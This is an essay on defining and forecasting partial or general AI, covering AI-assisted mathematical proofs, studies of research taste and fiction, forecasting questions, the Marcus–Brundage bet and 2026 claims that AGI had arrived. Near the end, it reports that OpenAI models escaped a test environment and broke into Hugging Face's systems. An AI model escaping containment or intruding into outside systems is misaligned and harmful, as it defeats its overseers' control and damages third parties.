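Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. Prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how wrong that estimate can be. Alpöge, an expert who had been interested in the problem since his student days, found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. In his account, which MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes, he began in an easier area of mathematics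 and then steered the work toward one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a vital suggestion near the end.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Other mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. People can't usefully read it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

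People contributed less to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, which were written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

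Another OpenAI result concerns multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers used constantly in computer graphics and AI. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how AI settled the question in two stages. In October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers have since proved independently. On November 24, it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. With the new method, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

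The clearest account of how researchers and AI divided the work comes from three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. On November 23 they posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cable routes joining a hundred towns. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Researchers had known since 1995 how to achieve this with random choices, but not without them. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They used GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, and checked, simplified and clarified its work.

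### Is it only search?

A skeptic can accept all these proofs and still deny that they required exceptional creativity. Because a computer can check a proof, thousands of agents can try different approaches until one works. People also chose the problems. Riemann's great achievement was to connect prime numbers with a function that seemed unrelated to them, which gave later mathematicians a new subject to study. On this view, only a creative person could have posed the question that Claude helped to answer.

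The search is harder than the first part of the objection implies. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten reasonable choices at each, giving 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes. If 10,000 agents each tried a billion routes per second for 88 hours, they would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them, a tiny fraction. A checker can confirm that a finished proof is right, but it can't be used to decide which unfinished ones to continue, so the agents must have had a good sense of where to look.

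Mullainathan makes a similar point about a May 2026 result in which AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. But he adds that the AI still combined ideas from the existing literature, and he does not see the result as a sudden discovery from an unexpected direction, the way Einstein's was.

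People can also be counted as great for answering a question that someone else posed. Andrew Wiles is famous for proving a theorem that Pierre de Fermat had stated some 350 years earlier. A definition based on performance should credit a machine in the same way, after deducting whatever people contributed.

The part of the objection about new concepts is harder to answer. None of these results has yet produced a new theory, or a concept of the kind Benson-Tilsen asked for, that other mathematicians want to use. The 250,000-page proof may contain such concepts, but someone would have to find them. The proof is only about two weeks old, and a field can take decades to absorb an important idea. In the natural sciences, progress also depends on experiments, which are far slower than a proof checker. Astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to confirm that the Sun bends starlight as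 Einstein had predicted.

AI has therefore shown exceptional ability to solve problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but not yet the ability to found a new field or transform our understanding of nature.

### Choosing which ideas to pursue

If the creative part of science is deciding what to work on, researchers can test that separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested it by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected by chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50%.

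With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model in August may therefore have been little better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be no worse than chance. People's 77% is well above that range. But the experts' opinion defines the right answer, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Nobody knows yet which proposals would lead to something important.

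Models do much better when they can try out their ideas. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Unlike in *TASTE*, the model could learn from every experiment whether it was on the right track. Good research judgment may depend heavily on such feedback, for both machines and people, and the questions that start a new field usually offer very little of it.

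### Fiction that readers prefer

Fiction is a useful comparison with mathematics because there is no proof checker for a novel. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked AI models and graduates of writing programs to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A group of 159 readers compared the passages without knowing which ones AI had written.

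When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers, who had training in writing, strongly preferred the human passages, while other readers had mixed opinions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the expert readers preferred the AI's passages for both style and quality.

These were 2025 models, so current ones may need less help. The study shows that AI can do skilled professional work in fiction, at least over a page or so. The study can't show whether AI has exceptional creativity, because the task was to imitate styles that other people had invented. A great novelist has to sustain a book for hundreds of pages and write in a way that nobody has before.

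Choosing between two passages also can't show whether a model keeps producing similar work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another than the stories written without them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may not have the same effect. Still, anyone looking for a new literary style would have to compare many works, since a style that seems fresh at first can become stale after several stories.

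### The order in which abilities arrived

People who rank machine intelligence usually put exceptional achievements at the top. Legg's minimal AGI comes before his full AGI, and the San Diego professors place revolutionary discoveries in their highest tier. The phrase "AGI minus creativity" also suggests that engineers would build ordinary intelligence first and add exceptional creativity later.

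AI has often managed difficult intellectual tasks before everyday ones, contrary to expectation. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, at a time when no computer could recognize a cup. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to give computers an adult's performance on intelligence tests than a one-year-old's perception and movement. Language models seemed to restore the expected order for a while, because they could chat about daily life years before they could do serious mathematics.

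By November 2026 the order had partly reversed again. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that experts had sought for decades, but it still gets a few simple questions wrong every time. Both results come from the same model, so the contrast can't come from comparing different systems, as it could if the exceptional results all came from unreleased models.

The reversal is only partial, because the best models answer nearly all short everyday questions correctly and their exceptional results are concentrated in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The two kinds of ability are also judged by very different standards. One great result is enough to make a reputation, so a system that makes progress on 9% of unsolved problems is a historic success, while an assistant that fails at 9% of ordinary tasks is unreliable. Even a system with the same success rate at both would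 therefore seem much better at mathematics than at office work.

Existing AI systems may therefore not fit the description of partial AGI as an ordinary mind without genius. They can do some things that almost no human can, but they still lack some abilities that most adults have. Anyone who wants to keep the target has to decide whether "without exceptional creativity" means that the machine doesn't need such creativity or that it must lack it. Under the first meaning, a system that reasons well in daily life and also proves great theorems would qualify, which makes sense for an employer. Under the second, the same system would be disqualified. Someone who wants a useful assistant that can't invent new weapons might prefer the second meaning, but would then have to test for what the machine can't do. A machine may already be too inventive to pass that test before it can handle a week of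 ordinary tasks.

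## Using a partial target in forecasts and public claims

People can leave a target like "everyday reasoning without exceptional creativity" vague until they bet on it or announce that a machine has reached it. Then someone has to answer yes or no, and the answer often depends on details that seemed minor when people wrote the rules.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus combines estimates from anyone who wants to predict when an event will happen. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has four criteria that a typical college-educated person should find easy. Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a stricter standard. A copy of Barnett's question on the Longterm Wiki requires only that at least some people can do each task.

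| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
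| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes some common sense to understand. In "The lamp didn't fit in the box because it was too big", "it" means the lamp, but if we change "big" to "small", "it" means the box.

One system has to meet all four criteria and be able to explain how it solved an exam problem or describe its progress in the game, so a bundle of four separate programs wouldn't count. Neither question requires exceptional creativity. The first is close to a partial AGI target, while the second also requires specialist knowledge that most adults lack and a robot body that an office assistant doesn't need.

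The mathematics criterion is outdated. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, and by November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a system can be far better at mathematics than the criterion requires and still not clearly meet it, because the criterion also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A company that trains its models on much of the internet can hardly show this.

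The conversation criterion has the opposite problem. A forum post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. Judges can learn a new model's habits and change their questions, while an old exam stays the same. The machine also has to hide its strengths, because proving a difficult theorem in seconds would make the judges suspicious. Someone also has to organize the test, and the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, was last held in 2019. No program ever won its silver medal.

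Barnett has since called his own criteria out of date and written another question based on a long Turing test with expert judges. An AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people taking part. With five people, it only has to seem more human than one of them, so one unconvincing person could help it pass.

### A forecast that moved the wrong way

This table shows how the median forecasts for the two questions have changed.

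| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Earlier in 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first figure comes from The Decoder and the others from Metaculus. The last row dates from some time after mid-May. Forecasters were still very uncertain then, with the middle half of the combined forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

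The 2023 forecasts of a weakly general AI by January 2026 look too optimistic, since that date passed without one. Yet Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated its progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

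Both can be right, because Todd compared forecasts with what AI became able to do, while the Metaculus question also depends on whether anyone runs a suitable Turing test and can verify the training data. From October 2025 to the latest forecast, the predicted date for general AI moved almost three years closer, while the date for weakly general AI hardly changed. Forecasters may have raised their opinion of AI that year without becoming more confident that anyone would run the test.

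Another Metaculus forecast implies that superintelligent AI could arrive before "general AI", the reverse of the order their names suggest. The median gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI". This comparison is rough because it adds medians and different people answered the questions.

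### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. By their count, ordinary adults could be expected to do four of the tasks, two require an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. This table groups the tasks in the order they listed them.

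| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 1. Watch a new film, follow its plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions |
| | 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and conflicts |
| | 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious made-up facts |
| | 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
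| Expert | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
| Most capable people | 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction |
| | 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays |
| | 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries |
| | 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

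For tasks 7 to 9, the AI must have little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. Companies may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. A task counts if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built the product. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and may take months.

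Only tasks 7, 8 and 9 clearly require exceptional creativity. Turning a proof into computer-checkable form takes great skill, but someone else has already had the main idea. A machine could therefore do seven tasks without exceptional creativity, and a very capable partial AGI could have won the bet for Brundage if he and Marcus had set the number at seven. Because they set it at eight, the machine also needs one prize-level achievement, plus another for each of those seven tasks it fails.

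Suppose AI has a 90% chance of managing each of the seven other tasks by the deadline and a 20% chance of managing each prize-level task, and that the results are independent. It has about a 27% chance of managing at least eight tasks and a 67% chance of managing at least seven. Changing the passing score by one task affects the forecast more than most disagreements about how fast AI is improving.

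Marcus has staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. Both have promised to donate their money whatever happens, and the winner only chooses the charity, so these odds don't imply that Brundage is at least about 91% sure of winning, as they would in an ordinary bet. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance. The same page showed a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, so doubts about reading can't explain much of his lead.

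Several people who commented on Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that writing prize-winning books or making Nobel-caliber discoveries would show much more than AGI. Another worried about flukes, since an AI that writes one brief without inventing a case may invent one in the next. The judges can address this by asking for many briefs. The terms for the mathematics task already suggest that the AI should succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

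In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree. The mathematics task now looks within reach because AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in November, although that was one very large proof and the task requires 20 varied ones. The recent mathematical discoveries could also start an argument about task 9. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and it would be hard to say that the AI had little or no help with the Riemann hypothesis, because a mathematician steered that work.

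### Legg's forecast and Khoja's

Shane Legg's forecast comes closest to partial AGI. In December 2025, he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. According to the news site Digg, on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%.

Legg's confidence rose by more than the change from 50% to 65% suggests, because less time was left. If the chance is the same every month, 50% over the 25 months to the end of 2027 is about 3% a month, while 65% over the last 13 of those months is about 8% a month. If his original deadline was the end of 2028, the earlier rate was about 2% a month.

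Legg's procedure for recognizing minimal AGI could settle the forecast, but its second stage, the search for failures, takes months. A company that finished its machine in November 2027 would probably not have the result before 2028. Legg would therefore have to say whether the forecast date refers to when the machine is finished or when the search ends.

In AI Frontiers, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These figures imply a 60% chance of such a release in 2029 or 2030 if there has been none by the end of 2028. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

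GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, so a model needs 38 more points to reach the target of 95. Khoja and Laura Hiscott divide progress in AI into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs like the first reasoning models of 2024, and rarer changes that reshape the field. They expect ordinary engineering to supply most of the missing points. For example, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025 on part of a spatial reasoning test, compared with 88.9% for people. Khoja and Hiscott think only long-term memory storage still needs a breakthrough.

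Khoja's target of 95 excludes a model with no memory storage. That domain is worth ten points, so such a model could reach 90, but reaching 95 requires at least half of those points. Neither the target nor the score itself requires exceptional creativity.

Someone has to test the models to settle Khoja's forecast, and without a fixed exam, two testers could give the same model 93 and 96. Because Khoja helped design the score, a forecast this close to the threshold should be judged by testers who had no part in that design, preferably chosen in advance.

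### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." One reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry's disagreement about AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission, even a spiritual one.

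His reply refers to a contract under which reaching AGI would once have had legal consequences. The companies have since replaced that condition with a fixed period. It is much easier to agree on when a period ends than on whether a system meets a disputed definition of AGI.

Huxiu also reports that three OpenAI executives gave different answers about how far the company had got. One expected AGI by the end of the year, one put progress at 80%, and Brockman talked about a concept. The 80% figure has no unit, which is also the problem with "75% AGI".

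Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman as suggesting that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and possibly to this model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares this with dating the smartphone era to an early phone that lacked many features of today's phones. This is a fair reading of those remarks, but Brockman also made a claim about the present when he told another interviewer that he personally thought "we're there".

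On September 6, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the research firm Forrester. Forrester agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it also criticizes Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, for moving the debate from that paper's standard of a well-educated adult to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

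The criticism is reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI means matching a well-educated adult can't fairly reject a machine because it hasn't written a prize-winning novel. But Marcus could have made his main objection under either standard, since Huang hadn't shown that Astra met any.

*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved. Legg is a director and the managing editor of the new institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds closer to Hassabis's high standard than to Legg's minimal AGI. However, the essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and such failures would rule out minimal AGI too.

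### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which organizes an academic conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed. It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a level of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

The published results were uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. For Turing's conversation test and the Lovelace Test, the comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests on the list, such as the coffee test, require a robot.

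The best evidence of everyday reasoning in Astra was its nearly full score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, though ARC Prize doesn't regard that as proof of AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general" in the name.

If Walsh is right, people can still check a claim about AGI, as long as whoever makes it chooses a set of tests and a passing score. The AGI Society's list can't replace that choice because some of its tests are much harder than others. A company could point to the ones its model passes while a critic points to the rest.

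### Which claims could anyone check?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a method for judging definitions of AGI before anyone applies them to machines. The method scores each definition on five criteria for how well it can settle a public claim. It then considers who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular answer, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the rules.

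Aguilera Briones tried the method on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or how much time and help they get. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim could be certified only under a definition based on task performance, and not under definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or efficient learning. An economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

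Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that other people need to repeat the work. Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. For example, it cites a best result of 24% in the 2025 ARC competition, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 95.8% on the same version of the test, so a new assessment might reach a different verdict on efficient learning.

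The basic questions are still useful for the claims and forecasts of 2026.

| Claim or forecast | What counts | Passing score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: the AGI era | Not specified | Not specified | People looking back in a few years |
| Huang: AGI has arrived | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Mental tasks people can typically do | Pass the tests, then months without a failure | Teams of testers |
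| Khoja: AGI score | Ten domains of ability | 95 points | Anyone who runs the tests |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks | Eight | Judges both men accept |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Four tasks in one system | All four | The site's administrators |

Brockman could have made his claim checkable by using the definition in OpenAI's charter. He would then have needed evidence about work across the economy, such as a GDPval result for Astra, which OpenAI didn't publish.

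Almost everyone in the dispute had a stake in the answer. OpenAI sells Astra, Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, Legg works for a competitor, and Marcus wants to win a bet. These interests don't make them wrong, but they are a good reason to let someone else apply the test. Marcus and Brundage handled this better than the companies, because both must accept the judges and agree to any change in the tasks.

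### What a partial target is useful for

Employers and governments can use a partial target to plan for changes in work. Few jobs require exceptional creativity, so they need to know when machines can work without supervision more than when AI will write its first great novel. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months. A shopkeeper needs the judgment to avoid such mistakes far more than exceptional creativity.

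A government couldn't use a date for partial AGI to predict how many jobs will disappear. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both effects appeared while people were still arguing about whether AGI existed. Bauschard similarly argues that schools may have to change what they teach well before a machine meets every definition of AGI.

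Partial AGI is less useful for judging danger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened before OpenAI announced any AGI era. A machine can be very good at finding security holes and still misunderstand a simple request. A safety rule should therefore depend on the dangerous ability itself, because a rule that applies only at partial AGI could come too late.

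The timing of partial AGI affects which projects researchers should start. Someone planning five years of work on AI safety might begin now on questions that need long thought and leave routine experiments until machines can run them cheaply. The Metaculus date for general AI is a poor guide for this choice, because it also depends on a robot assembling a model car. A forecast of when AI can run a week of experiments without help would be more useful.

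*AI and Its Consequences*, published in Khoja's newsletter, gives several forecasts for particular capabilities. It gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will complete software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with a success rate of at least 50%. METR's horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026 suggests this has already happened. Another forecast gives a 40% chance of a system that can judge whether a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they have deliberately touched. The system must miss fewer than 1% of obvious violations.

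People can check forecasts like these without agreeing on what intelligence is. They can also find out who forecasts well, as Todd did. The chess example tests something that a careful person who knows the rules can do by watching, and we may learn more about everyday perception from it than from another difficult mathematics problem.

Using particular capabilities as targets has drawbacks too. A company can train a model for one task without making it better at anything else, and the SAT criterion shows how quickly a well-chosen task can lose its value. Forecasters can reduce both problems by asking many questions with deadlines only a year or two away, then replacing the ones that have become too easy. This works less well for 2035, because nobody knows which tasks will still be difficult. For forecasts that far ahead, a broad target may be the only practical choice, but whoever sets it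 should decide now who will judge it and what will happen if one of its tests no longer exists.
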